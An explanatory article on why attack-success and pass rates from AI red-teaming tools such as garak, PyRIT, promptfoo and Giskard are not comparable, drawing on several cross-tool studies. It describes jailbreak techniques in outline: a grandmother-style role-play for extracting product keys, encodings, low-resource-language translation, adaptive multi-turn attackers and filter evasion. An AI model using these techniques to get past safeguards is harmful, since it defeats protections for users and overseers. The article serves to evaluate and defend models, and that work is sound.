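# Why pass rates from different AI red-teaming tools are not comparable, and how to calibrate them

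## What does a red-teaming tool measure when it reports a pass rate?

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) trace the term to warfare and cybersecurity. They write that for language models it generally means drawing undesirable behaviour out of a model through interaction, usually a dialogue. People can do this by hand. A red-teaming tool, or scanner, automates it by running adversarial prompts against an AI system and scoring the replies. Examples are garak, PyRIT, promptfoo and Giskard.

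Red-teaming tools often end a run by reporting a pass rate, the percentage of attacks that the system withstood. This number depends on the tool as well as the system, just as an exam mark depends on who set and marked the exam as well as on the candidate. Each tool has its own attacks and its own way of judging the responses, so several tools can test the same model and produce very different pass rates.

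### One probe, from goal to percentage

A red-teaming tool tests a target, which is a model or an application built around one, together with its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation), settings and filters. A new filter therefore changes the target, even if the model stays the same.

garak's developers give a fairly mild example of an attack. The goal is to get product keys for commercial software out of the target. The technique is a sentimental role-play, in which the user asks the model for comfort of the kind a late relative used to give, by reciting such keys. In garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* the developers keep goal and technique apart, so that one technique can carry many goals and many techniques can serve one goal. They describe the feature as experimental and incomplete as of July 2026. The software inserts the goal into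 a template, and the result is a prompt.

A probe is a harmful goal together with the prompt or dialogue that pursues it. A tool's probe library is the set of all probes it can draw on, whether it stores them or writes them during the run. In garak, a "probe" is larger: a module that looks for a single kind of vulnerability and, according to garak's *Vulnerability probes*, sometimes sends thousands of prompts. Two projects that report numbers of "probes" may therefore be counting different things.

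The target then replies. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the target can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, and a tool may send the same prompt more than once. The garak project description for version 0.15.0 gives ten replies per prompt as the default.

A judge then decides whether each reply is a success for the attacker. The judge may be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model, and different projects call it a detector, scorer, evaluator or grader. A run often produces tens of thousands of replies, so nobody reads them all by hand, as garak's *Understanding detectors* explains.

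Suppose the target answers the product-key request with a bedtime story that contains no key. One of garak's judges searches the reply for known refusal phrases, which its developers took from a collection of ChatGPT conversations. According to the garak reference pages, it records a successful attack if it finds none, so it would count this story as a success. Another judge passes the reply to a language model, by default Meta's Llama 3 70B, with instructions to look for harmful content that achieves the goal. Under those instructions, which the garak developers adapted from a research benchmark called JailbreakBench, a willing but harmless answer is safe, so this judge would record the same story as a failed attack.

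Many judges return a score, and a cut-off turns it into a verdict. The default cut-off in garak's *Scan evaluation* is 0.5, and any score at or above it is a "hit". The default in Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* documentation is 0.3. A reply that scores 0.4 would therefore pass under garak's default but count as a breach under Strands Agents' default.

The rest is arithmetic. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful, and the pass rate is what remains:

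ASR = successful attacks ÷ attacks scored

Pass rate = 1 − ASR

Fifty prompts with ten replies each give 500 attempts. If the judge marks 50 of them as successful attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) is 10% and the pass rate is 90%.

garak's scores depend partly on what its developers chose to count. The pass rate's denominator leaves out replies that the judge could not score. When several judges score the same reply, garak's table of techniques against goals counts that reply once per judge. garak's *Reporting* also describes a second measure, the share of prompts for which at least one of several attempts succeeded. The report file gives this measure as the attacker's success rate, so a higher number is worse, unlike in the main score, which is a pass rate.

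garak also attaches a 95% confidence interval to the attack success rate by default, provided that there are at least 30 results. The interval allows for sampling error and, where figures on the judge's accuracy exist, for the judge's mistakes. It cannot tell the reader what a different probe library would have produced.

### How the four tools fill in these steps

NVIDIA and a community of contributors maintain garak as open-source software, according to the garak home page. *Garak Evaluar*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, lists three releases between May and September 2026, the last being v0.17.0. Much of the library consists of stored prompts that reproduce known attacks, such as text encodings that get past filters, attempts to make a model repeat its training data, and requests for malware. Some probes adapt to the target. An early one uses a small attacking model that reacts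 to each of the target's replies and tries to provoke toxic language.

Counts of the library's size vary by source and date. The developers of Augustus, a rival scanner, credit garak with more than 160 probes. The number of requests in a full scan is more informative, and it changes quickly. NVIDIA sells garak's probes to companies through a service called Auditor, and one edition of its *Create an Auditor Configuration* puts the default scan at about 29,000 requests to the target. The edition for the next release, 25.11, gives about 79,070, so a customer who ran the default scan before and after that update ran two different tests.

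PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team. In many of its multi-turn attacks, a second language model controlled by PyRIT reads each of the target's replies and writes the next message, until a judge decides that the attack has reached its objective or the exchange hits a turn limit (PyRIT, *Multi-Turn Attacks*). Other multi-turn attacks send a fixed sequence of prompts. The user chooses the judge. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) says the options include true/false verdicts, graded scales and classifications, scored by a language model, Microsoft's content-safety service or the user's own code. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers work for Dreadnode, which has a competing product, but this part of their paper only describes how PyRIT works.

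promptfoo writes its attacks for the application in front of it. The fullest account comes from the vendor: Ian Webster, co-founder and chief executive of the company, describes in Webster, in *Promptfoo vs Garak*, how the tool analyses the target's system prompt and purpose and then uses AI models to generate thousands of attacks to match. For a human-resources chatbot it might ask for the salaries of a whole department, or pose as the chief executive to see the records of dismissed employees. The company publishes the core under the open-source MIT licence and sells an enterprise edition. Augustus's developers count 119 plugins and 36 strategies in promptfoo, which are units of a different kind from garak's probes. Dheekonda and colleagues add that the user defines a run in a configuration file and that the tool grades the replies automatically.

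Webster contrasts this with garak, which he describes as a static library limited to single-turn replies. That description is out of date, since garak's reference pages now list judges for multi-turn attacks. These judges skip the preparatory turns and score only the adversarial turn.

Giskard has changed as well. In 2024 Derczynski and colleagues, who develop a rival tool, called its probe set small and not focused on security. Giskard's own current documentation describes probes that generate adversarial messages about fraud, cybercrime, drugs and violence. Giskard's *Harmful Content Generation* also lists attacks that escalate over a conversation and attacks in which an automated agent plays the human adversary.

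A high pass rate on garak's stored prompts is mostly evidence that the target resists attacks that are already public, and developers may have trained their models against the best known of these. With promptfoo, a high pass rate means that the target resisted most of the attacks the attacking model generated for that application. Even within promptfoo, then, scores for two applications come from different tests.

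### Fixed tests and configurable frameworks

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a target. It places them on a spectrum from benchmark-style tools to evaluation harnesses. Benchmark-style tools (CSET's example is garak) supply a ready-made set of prompts and a fixed procedure, which makes them convenient but hard to change. Evaluation harnesses (its example is Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute) supply the software for running tests but leave the user to provide the test data and much of the code.

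The distinction depends on the threat model, which specifies which goals count, what the attacker may do and what counts as success. CSET compares the tester to a team that a bank hires to break into its vault. A team given lockpicks and rope tests the building, while a team given personnel files tests whether an employee can be talked into opening the door. A bank that passes the first test may still fail the second. A tool's prompts, formats and degree of automation likewise amount to a built-in threat model, whether or not the user ever wrote one down.

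The name and version of a benchmark-style tool partly identify the test, but those of a harness identify almost nothing because the user assembled the test. PyRIT is closer to a harness, though PyRIT's *Garak Scenarios* offers a ready-made set of encoding attacks modelled on garak's. garak is less fixed than its place in the survey suggests. By default it runs all its probes with the judges that each probe recommends, but garak's *Getting Started* shows how to select a single probe or family of probes. A supplier who reports "90% on garak" may therefore have run every probe or only the encoding attacks.

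Over half of the tools that CSET assessed used AI models to score replies, and none provided explicit infrastructure for human scoring. CSET found no discussion in any tool's documentation of how reliable the automatic scores were. At least one tool, garak, has since begun to fill that gap. *Detector Quality Metrics* describes a file of results from tests of garak's judges on labelled examples, including their precision (the share of the successes they report that are real) and recall (the share of real successes they catch).

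### What people use the number for

A pass rate summarizes thousands of exchanges as a single percentage, and CSET notes that such summaries are a primary feature of most red-teaming reports. The system card OpenAI released with GPT-5 includes figures like these. A company choosing between two models can run the same scan on both and compare the pass rates. This is the most defensible use, as long as the tool, version, probes, judge and settings are the same. The percentage still doesn't show which attacks succeeded, and CSET warns that summarizing results this way is especially risky when an AI judge's verdicts are noisy.

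Other teams use the pass rate to decide whether to ship a new release. Webster reports that promptfoo's users often run a small subset of tests on every proposed code change and a full scan each night. This is sensible, but the subset and the full scan are different tests, so a drop from 96% in the afternoon to 91% overnight need not mean that the application got worse.

Pass rates also reach people outside the company. promptfoo maps its results to the EU AI Act and to security frameworks such as the risk list of OWASP, a software-security organisation, and produces reports ready to share. A customer who receives only the percentage cannot tell how hard the test was. Rubinlake advises against using garak pass rates as the only condition for a release, and against comparing them across probes or versions. It reports that garak's own maintainers write that the scores have no scientific validity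 as a normalised scale. For context, garak's report also shows how a target did relative to other recently tested models.

Much red teaming doesn't require a pass rate. Derczynski and colleagues built garak for exploration and discovery, and they argue that benchmarks lose value as attackers invent new methods and defenders tune their systems to the known ones. Garak produces a summary and a "hit log", which lists the exchanges that its judge counted as successful attacks. If a developer finds a prompt in the log that makes a support chatbot reveal another customer's address, that is a flaw to fix even if the prompt works only one time in five hundred. Differences between tools are useful here, because a second tool may find a flaw that the first one missed. An empty hit log is harder to interpret, because it covers only the attacks that the tool tried.

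## How far apart are the results when several tools test the same models?

In late 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted about nine in ten jailbreaks from PyRIT and from Giskard, but fewer than half of garak's. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its own safeguards. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research reported these figures in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), which they believe was the first hands-on comparison of such tools.

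### Four tools and four models

The fourth tool was CyberSecEval, a test suite from Meta that focuses on insecure and malicious code. The targets were GPT-4o, Cohere's Command R, Meta's LLaMA 3 8B and Mistral AI's Mistral Small. Each tool sent its own prompts, about 5,000 in all, and scored the replies with its own judge. The tools had few attacks in common, so the researchers sorted about 35 attack types into five categories. Jailbreaks are the only category that all four tools cover.

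Attack success rates for jailbreaks, rounded to whole percentages:

| Tool | Prompts | Command R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |

The widest gap is for Command R, which has a pass rate of 92% on PyRIT and 27% on garak. The order of the models also changes between tools. Command R's pass rate is 22 percentage points higher than Mistral Small's on PyRIT but 39 points lower on Giskard. A difference in harshness alone would not reorder the models this way, and a buyer choosing between these two could reach opposite conclusions depending on the tool.

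A rank correlation puts a number on how well two orderings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. Spearman's version takes the difference d between a model's two ranks, squares it and adds up the squares over all n models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1)

garak and Giskard both rank Command R as the weakest model and Mistral Small as the next weakest, but they put LLaMA 3 8B and GPT-4o in opposite orders. Two models are therefore one rank out, Σd² is 2, and the correlation is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.4 for garak with PyRIT and 0 for PyRIT with Giskard. With four models these figures only illustrate the problem. There are 24 ways to order four models, and four of them would agree with garak's order at 0.8 or better, so a random order would do as well one time in six.

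Sampling noise also explains some of the reshuffling. Giskard's rates for LLaMA 3 8B and GPT-4o correspond to nine and seven successes out of 90, so their order depends on two prompts. PyRIT's rates for three of the models are within two percentage points of each other, while the sampling error on 310 prompts is about three points either way. In CyberSecEval, only six points separate the best model from the worst. The reversal between Command R and Mistral Small, however, is much too large to be sampling error.

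### How often the judges were wrong

Errors by the tools' judges could explain some of these gaps. To measure these errors, Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 attacks and their replies by hand and compared the labels with the tools' verdicts. They used the results to calculate a margin of error for each tool, category and model. For jailbreaks, the margins are 11 to 17 percentage points for garak, 11 to 14 for CyberSecEval and 3 to 13 for Giskard. The largest margin in any category is 26 points, for garak's judges on one set of Command R replies. The researchers equate this margin with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks.

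They rate PyRIT's judges, which are language models, as the most reliable, but some of the figures behind that rating look odd. PyRIT's margins for jailbreaks on Command R and LLaMA 3 8B are listed as 0.01% and 0.03%, yet the team labelled only 120 of its single-turn prompts, so one mistake would be 0.8%. These entries may be fractions printed as percentages, which would make them 1% and 3%. PyRIT's margin for Mistral Small is 15.8%, so its judges were not reliable in every case.

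Two of the paper's examples show errors in opposite directions. In the first, a model playing a role described itself as "able and willing to make unethical content". One of Giskard's rules treats the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so Giskard recorded the successful attack as a failure. In the second, a prompt asked for help with hacking a school's computer system and the model refused. Giskard uses a language model to write safety requirements for some of its tests, and here it generated a requirement that the assistant give users a way to report problems. The refusal didn't include one, so the judge recorded a successful attack.

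These errors are serious, but they do not seem large enough to explain the differences between tools in the table. If each GPT-4o rate moves by its full margin in the direction that brings the tools together, garak's 55% falls to 38%, while PyRIT's 9% rises to 18% and Giskard's 8% to 11%. That still leaves garak at least 20 points above the other two.

That calculation depends on margins that may be too small. The team kept only replies that were clearly a success or a failure and left out the ambiguous ones, which a judge is most likely to get wrong. The labels also cover a narrow range of attacks. For example, garak's jailbreak category combines five attack types, but all 120 of its labelled prompts came from one collection.

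### Why the 2024 figures are only a snapshot

The categories make the tools look more alike than they are. In code generation, Mistral Small has an attack success rate of 82% on garak and 14% on CyberSecEval. In this category, garak's probes are requests for malware, while many of CyberSecEval's give the model the ten lines of code that come before a known insecure practice and check whether it reproduces the flaw. A model could refuse to write malware and still reproduce insecure code, so there is no reason to expect the two rates to match. Jailbreaks are a more natural category, but garak's set includes text encodings and role-plays, while Giskard's consists of prompt injections and strings of control characters.

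The prompt sets also vary in size, from 20 prompts for PyRIT's multi-turn attacks to 2,852 for garak's "context and continuation" category, which mostly concerns biased or offensive text. That category contains over half of all the prompts in the study. Combining garak's results for Command R into a single percentage would give an attack success rate of about 37%, half the jailbreak rate in the table.

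For some attacks, Giskard and PyRIT at the time provided a workflow instead of a ready-made test, so the researchers built those attacks themselves by following the instructions. PyRIT's low rates therefore come from one possible setup of the tool.

Finally, the team used old versions of the tools: garak 0.9, Giskard 2.14 and a development build of PyRIT 0.2. All three have changed a good deal since, so the table is a poor guide to which tool is strictest today. It is better evidence that two respectable tools can differ by 65 points and can also rank the models differently.

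### DeepSeek-V4-Pro: two reports on one model

Newer tests, from 2026, disagree even more. In May, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), through the official interface of its Chinese developer, DeepSeek. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model blocked every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When FAR.AI then tried three attacks, one succeeded every time and the other two succeeded 99.6% of the time, with no subject area below 98%.

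FAR.AI's post does not state the number of requests or describe the judge. The missing description matters because changing the judge can move a rate across most of the scale. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 96.0% for one type of attack with keyword matching and 2.7% with a language model as the judge. However, Struppek and colleagues describe the replies as detailed and capable, so they apparently looked for more than the absence of a refusal.

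MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published nearly the opposite result in October. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. Each model received the requests first in plain form and then rewritten with known single-turn jailbreaks. The results cover 11 attacks. The judge, a group of language models, scores whether a reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. For most hazards, a reply counts as unsafe if it gets the top score on either measure.

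Across the eight models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% on jailbreak versions of the same requests, but for DeepSeek-V4-Pro the share fell.

The averages also rule out a rate like FAR.AI's. Even if the seven other models had answered every plain request safely, an average of 11.08% would put DeepSeek-V4-Pro at no more than 89%, and its rate under attack was even lower. The true figure is almost certainly far below 89%, since the other models also failed on some requests.

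Both reports can still be right. FAR.AI gives a separate rate for each of three attacks it chose for this model, while MLCommons averages over 11 attacks whose settings it tuned on other models. If one of those 11 attacks worked every time and the rest never did, the average would be 9%. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so FAR.AI's rates are the better guide to whether a determined person could get dangerous help from the model. MLCommons's average shows more about how the model handles a range of known attacks.

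MLCommons also tests hazards that FAR.AI did not, such as defamation and copyright infringement. The attacker's level of access explains less of the difference in results. Two of FAR.AI's attacks needed control over more than the user's message, which MLCommons does not allow, but the attack that always succeeded needed control over only that message. Outsiders cannot check whether MLCommons used that attack or a similar one, because MLCommons keeps its attacks secret so that developers cannot train against them. It also withholds each model's results by hazard, so nobody can compare the two reports on weapons alone.

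The fall may have occurred because DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised the jailbreaks, because it failed to understand the rewritten requests, or because the judge failed to understand the replies. Maple and colleagues cannot distinguish these explanations from their data, so they do not treat the fall as proof that the model is robust.

When the MLCommons team checked its judge against human labels, the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. At those rates, it would flag roughly 38% of replies from a perfectly safe model, but in the benchmark it flagged only 18.65% of replies under attack. The replies in the check must therefore have been harder to judge than those in the benchmark, so the judge's real accuracy on the benchmark is unknown.

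Results from the same organisation can be just as hard to compare. In an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark, attacks raised the share of unsafe replies by an average of 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions.

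Published rates do sometimes agree. SecurityWeek reported that Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tested an older model, DeepSeek-R1, with 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and that an automated attack succeeded on all 50. The US standards institute NIST later tested an updated version, R1-0528, with a common jailbreak. The model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US reference models. But when nearly every attack works, the rates from different tests can't differ much, so agreement on a very weak model is little reason to expect agreement on a stronger one.

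### GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and the size of the sample

Two 2026 reports that used multi-turn attacks appear to rank OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in opposite orders. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from Cisco, analysed 6,986 attacks on 15 closed models and found success rates of 23.50% against GPT-5.2 and 16.20% against Claude Opus 4.6. In *ADVERSA* (2026), which used three judges, the attacker broke GPT-5.2 in one conversation out of five and Claude Opus 4.6 in two out of five.

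These results don't contradict each other. One success in five is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 72%, and two in five with a rate from 5% to 85%. Both of Cisco's figures fall inside both ranges. The units also differ, because *ADVERSA* counts conversations while Cisco counts individual attacks, which average nearly five per conversation.

In *ADVERSA*, attacks on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in one of five conversations, but the attacking model refused to write three of the messages meant for Gemini. Gemini therefore looked stronger partly because it faced fewer attacks, which a percentage alone would not show.

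Cisco's own data contain a much firmer reversal. The dataset includes both multi-turn attacks and 2,006 single-turn prompts for every model. On the single-turn prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 looks far safer, with an attack success rate of 2.74% compared with 34.05% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Under multi-turn attack, the rate for GPT-5.4 rises to 24.68%, while the rate for Nova 2 Lite falls to 7.89%, the lowest of all 15 models. Cisco's existing evaluation process produced the verdicts in both parts, and Conley and Chang did not recheck them.

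## Why does the choice of probes change what the percentage means?

Cisco evaluated GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite using the same process, yet which model scored higher depended on the probes. A pass rate describes how a model handled one set of probes. People who quote it usually mean something broader, such as how well the model would resist real attackers, and that claim is reliable only to the extent that the probes resemble the attacks they have in mind.

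### What a rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a clinical trial to explain the problem. In the trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the people in the trial. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is making a claim about patients in general, using the trial's percentages to estimate survival rates in that larger population. Statisticians call the true quantity being estimated the estimand.

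If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, the new treatment could have looked better just because its patients had less time to die. A larger trial wouldn't have helped, because the two percentages estimate different quantities.

An attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate of a quantity that Chouldechova and colleagues define as the probability that an attack succeeds under a given threat model. Their threat model includes the success criteria, the attack conditions and a distribution of goals, which sets how much each kind of harmful request counts. A tool approximates the distribution of goals with its probes and the success criteria with its judge.

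On this account, two rates support a conclusion about which system is safer if their estimands are comparable, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each rate validly measures its own estimand. Comparing two-year survival with three-year survival violates coherence. A trial that lost track of the patients who died would violate validity, even if both groups had the same follow-up period.

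A precise definition of harm must also be relevant to safety. A tester could define a harmful reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure this perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues find that red-teaming studies seldom state their success criteria, so readers often have to use the probes to work out what a study was meant to measure.

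### Easy and hard probes

Two libraries can contain the same kinds of probe in different proportions. Suppose that 90% of the probes in library A are easy to withstand and 10% are hard, while library B is half easy and half hard. A model's pass rate is then:

Pass rate = (share of easy probes × pass rate on easy probes) + (share of hard probes × pass rate on hard probes)

For three invented models, this gives:

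| Model | Easy probes | Hard probes | Library A | Library B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 50% | 93% | 74% |
| Y | 80% | 20% | 74% | 50% |
| Z | 90% | 70% | 88% | 80% |

If one supplier tests model X with library B and another tests model Y with library A, both will report 74%. A buyer would conclude that the models perform equally well, although Y fails four out of five hard probes and X fails only one out of two. Running more probes of the same kinds would make both 74% figures more precise but would not reveal this difference.

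Using the same library for X and Y would solve this problem, since X does better than Y on both easy and hard probes and so leads on any mix. But the ranking of X and Z depends on the library. X leads by five points on library A and Z leads by six on library B, because X is better at resisting easy probes and Z is better at resisting hard ones.

Real models can swap places in the same way. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 jailbreak methods on nine models. A popular role-play prompt known as AIM succeeded for 93% of requests to ChatGLM3, a small model from Zhipu, and 62% of requests to GPT-4. Translating the requests into Zulu instead succeeded for 4% on ChatGLM3 and 76% on GPT-4. GPT-4 would therefore get the higher pass rate from a library of mostly role-play prompts, and ChatGLM3 from a library of mostly Zulu requests. Chu and colleagues suggest that less capable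 models cannot process such text. If so, ChatGLM3 passed because it didn't understand the requests, and how hard a probe is depends on the model.

The wording of the probes can change the pass rate greatly even when the goals stay the same. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with several sets of prompts based on the same 200 HarmBench goals. The average attack success rate was 18.4% for the plain HarmBench requests and 27.4% when a well-known type of role-play prompt came before them. It rose to 80.3% for a new set of prompts selected from jailbreaks that had worked on other models. The ten models' average pass rate therefore fell from about 82% on the plain requests to about 20% on the new set.

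Harder probes don't always separate models better, because a probe that defeats every model doesn't help rank them, and neither does one that defeats none. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many pairs of models each set separated, meaning that the 95% confidence intervals of the two models' ASRs did not overlap. The set with the highest average ASR, 81.8%, separated 71% of the pairs, while a slightly easier set, with an average of 73.3%, separated 84%.

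### How to weight the categories

Most libraries cover several kinds of attack, and someone has to decide how much each should count. garak's results in the 2024 comparison by Brokman and colleagues show how much this decision matters. The gradient-based attacks in the table are strings that software optimises using a model's internal calculations.

| Category | Prompts | ASR, GPT-4o | ASR, LLaMA 3 8B |
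|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 802 | 55% | 39% |
| Gradient-based | 41 | 50% | 36% |
| Context and continuation | 2,852 | 11% | 21% |
| Code generation | 252 | 65% | 46% |
| All prompts pooled | 3,947 | 24% | 26% |
| Average of the four categories | – | 45% | 35% |

GPT-4o's pass rate is 76% when all prompts are pooled and 55% when the category pass rates are averaged. The choice of method also changes which model looks safer. With the same prompts, replies and verdicts, GPT-4o is about three points ahead on the pooled figure and about ten points behind on the average.

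GPT-4o does better in only one category, "context and continuation", but that category contains 72% of the prompts. If the other three categories keep their relative sizes, GPT-4o has the better total only when "context and continuation" makes up more than about 62% of the prompts. The category is large because garak's developers had many prompts of that kind, and they need not have intended its effect on the total.

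Averaging the categories gives each of the 41 gradient-based prompts about 70 times the weight of a "context and continuation" prompt, so a few lucky replies can shift the total. It also treats biased text and working malware as equally important.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe one case in which the weights have a clear meaning. If the prompts in each category reflect the harmful requests that real users send to a deployed system, a difference between categories shows where the system misbehaves more often in practice. This approach suits a public chatbot with good logs, but it is less suitable for rare but very serious misuse, which would hardly affect the total.

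Without such a basis, even the categories within one report are hard to compare. In the paper's analogy, a model may have taken a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate speech. A lower pass rate on hate speech would then reflect the difficulty of the test more than the safety of the model.

### What happens when the probes are not harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues checked the 160 questions that Chu and colleagues used and found that a successful attack was often not a bad outcome, although the examples so far have assumed that it is.

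The questions cover 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of five large AI providers, with ten questions in each. Chu and colleagues selected questions from earlier collections, generated more with a language model, and had two people check that each one broke the relevant rule. They then asked the models the questions without any jailbreak. The baseline ASRs ranged from 31% for Llama 2 to 52% for Vicuna, which would mean that ordinary users could get harmful help a third to a half of the time just by asking.

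The baselines vary much more by category, from 3% for illegal activities to 94% for failing to disclose the use of AI. Six categories, including adult content, political activities and impersonation, average about 85%, while the other ten average about 15%.

Chu and colleagues take the high baselines as a sign of poor safety training. They suggest that the people who rated replies during training paid less attention to topics that seem less harmful, or that the companies accepted some violations to keep their models useful.

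Chouldechova and colleagues blame the questions. In the adult-content category, one question asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how subscriptions to adult websites work. They also compared the ten political questions with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one of the ten would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable to answer.

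Many of the political questions begin with "Can you" and ask whether the model can do something, but don't include the details it would need to do it. One asks for persuasive scripts for phoning constituents. Llama 3 answered with a generic template with blanks for the candidate's name and office, while the policy barred campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". Llama 3's baseline attack success rate in this category is 90%, yet it refused the only question that clearly broke the policy.

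The audit by Chouldechova and colleagues examined only one category question by question, and its ratings are a matter of judgement. Chu and colleagues also used a different standard, under which a question can be a violation regardless of the model's reply. But a pass rate is supposed to describe the model's behaviour, and on these questions a model could improve its score by refusing to explain how a subscription works. The audit's interpretation is more convincing, at least for the political category.

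The problem also affects comparisons between libraries, because they contain different shares of these questions. Chu and colleagues classified 100 requests sampled from AdvBench, another public collection, and found 27 about illegal activities, 18 about physical harm and 17 about malicious software, but only one about politics. If each category kept its baseline from the 160 questions, a library with AdvBench's mix would produce an ASR of about 10%, compared with about 41% for the 160 questions. This estimate assumes that requests in the same category are equally easy to refuse in both collections, but it shows how a fourfold difference could arise without any change in the models.

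### Why public probes lose force

The same library can measure something different when it is run again. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer who tests one version of a system on a public benchmark and then, without the testers' knowledge, adds the benchmark to the next version's training data. The score goes up, but it no longer estimates how the system would handle prompts it hasn't seen.

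Computer security has had this problem before. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) reports that researchers kept using intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for over a decade, although the data became obsolete within two years. It also warns of "bench-maxxing", or tuning models to the format of a benchmark. It hypothesizes that a model could score higher just by learning how such tests usually look, even if its developers kept every test question out of training.

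Chu and colleagues tested AIM, one of the three most popular prompts on a website that collected jailbreaks. It succeeded for 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 and none of those to Llama 3. Llama 3 answered 39% of the same questions when the researchers asked them directly, so adding the jailbreak made the model safer. Llama 3 probably recognised the prompt and refused whatever came with it. A tool that used only AIM prompts would give Llama 3 a perfect pass rate, even though another attack in the study succeeded against it 88% of the time.

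Chu and colleagues also repeated their attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks for seven months in 2024. After OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in February, all but one of the attacks became less successful. Prompts shared online lost most of their effect, while several methods that generate new prompts during the attack remained more effective. GPT-4 stayed on the same version, and its results changed little.

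A filter can have the same effect as new training. Chu and colleagues placed Prompt-Guard, a small filter from Meta, in front of the models. The average attack success rate of the strongest attack, which starts from a fixed template, fell from 87% to 0%. The rate for TAP, an attack that writes new prompts in response to the target's replies, fell only from 65% to 59%. A tool that relied on the fixed template would therefore make the filter look completely effective.

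*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best filter overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

The mix of prompts skews that comparison too. The public set includes about 500 harmless prompts, which a filter gets right by letting them through, while nearly all the new prompts are meant to be harmful. Young's published totals allow a rough correction. Among harmful prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the public ones and between 29% and 36% of the new ones, so its drop is real. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B appears to fall from 51.1% to 24.8%, but its apparent drop comes from the harmless prompts, since it caught only about 21% or 22% of the public harmful prompts and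 between 19% and 27% of the new ones.

Even for Qwen3Guard-8B, training on the public prompts is only one possible explanation. The new prompts read more like ordinary business or research questions, and Young accepts that this difference in style could explain the gap. One example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Many developers would want a model to answer that, so some of the filter's "errors" may have been correct decisions.

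A probe library can also go out of date without any training against it, because attackers change their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes how people find new jailbreaks after providers improve their models, and how the successful ones spread through social platforms. A high pass rate on old probes is still worth having, since anyone can copy a published attack, but each year it becomes a poorer measure of how well a model resists the attacks it is likely to face.

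### When each target gets its own probes

Tools that write their probes during the run avoid much of this ageing, but they make targets harder to compare. In the version of Giskard that Brokman and colleagues tested, the tool generated safety requirements for some attacks and used them both to write prompts and to judge the replies. Two applications could therefore face different goals and different success criteria. PyRIT's multi-turn attacks also vary between targets, because they adapt to each reply.

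Zhang and colleagues add that automated attacks often use unequal amounts of computing power on different models, and that small changes in the attacks' settings can greatly alter the success rate. A model may therefore look weak because the attack on it used more computing power.

Unequal testing also affects reports on the newest models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker and counted 1,315 harmful replies from Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, each confirmed by at least four of five judges. Fable 5.1 faced only half as many families of attack, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

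Targets don't all need to receive identical prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a system in Canada, where a fair test of toxic speech needs prompts in both English and French. Even if another system receives different prompts, a common definition of toxic speech can keep the results comparable.

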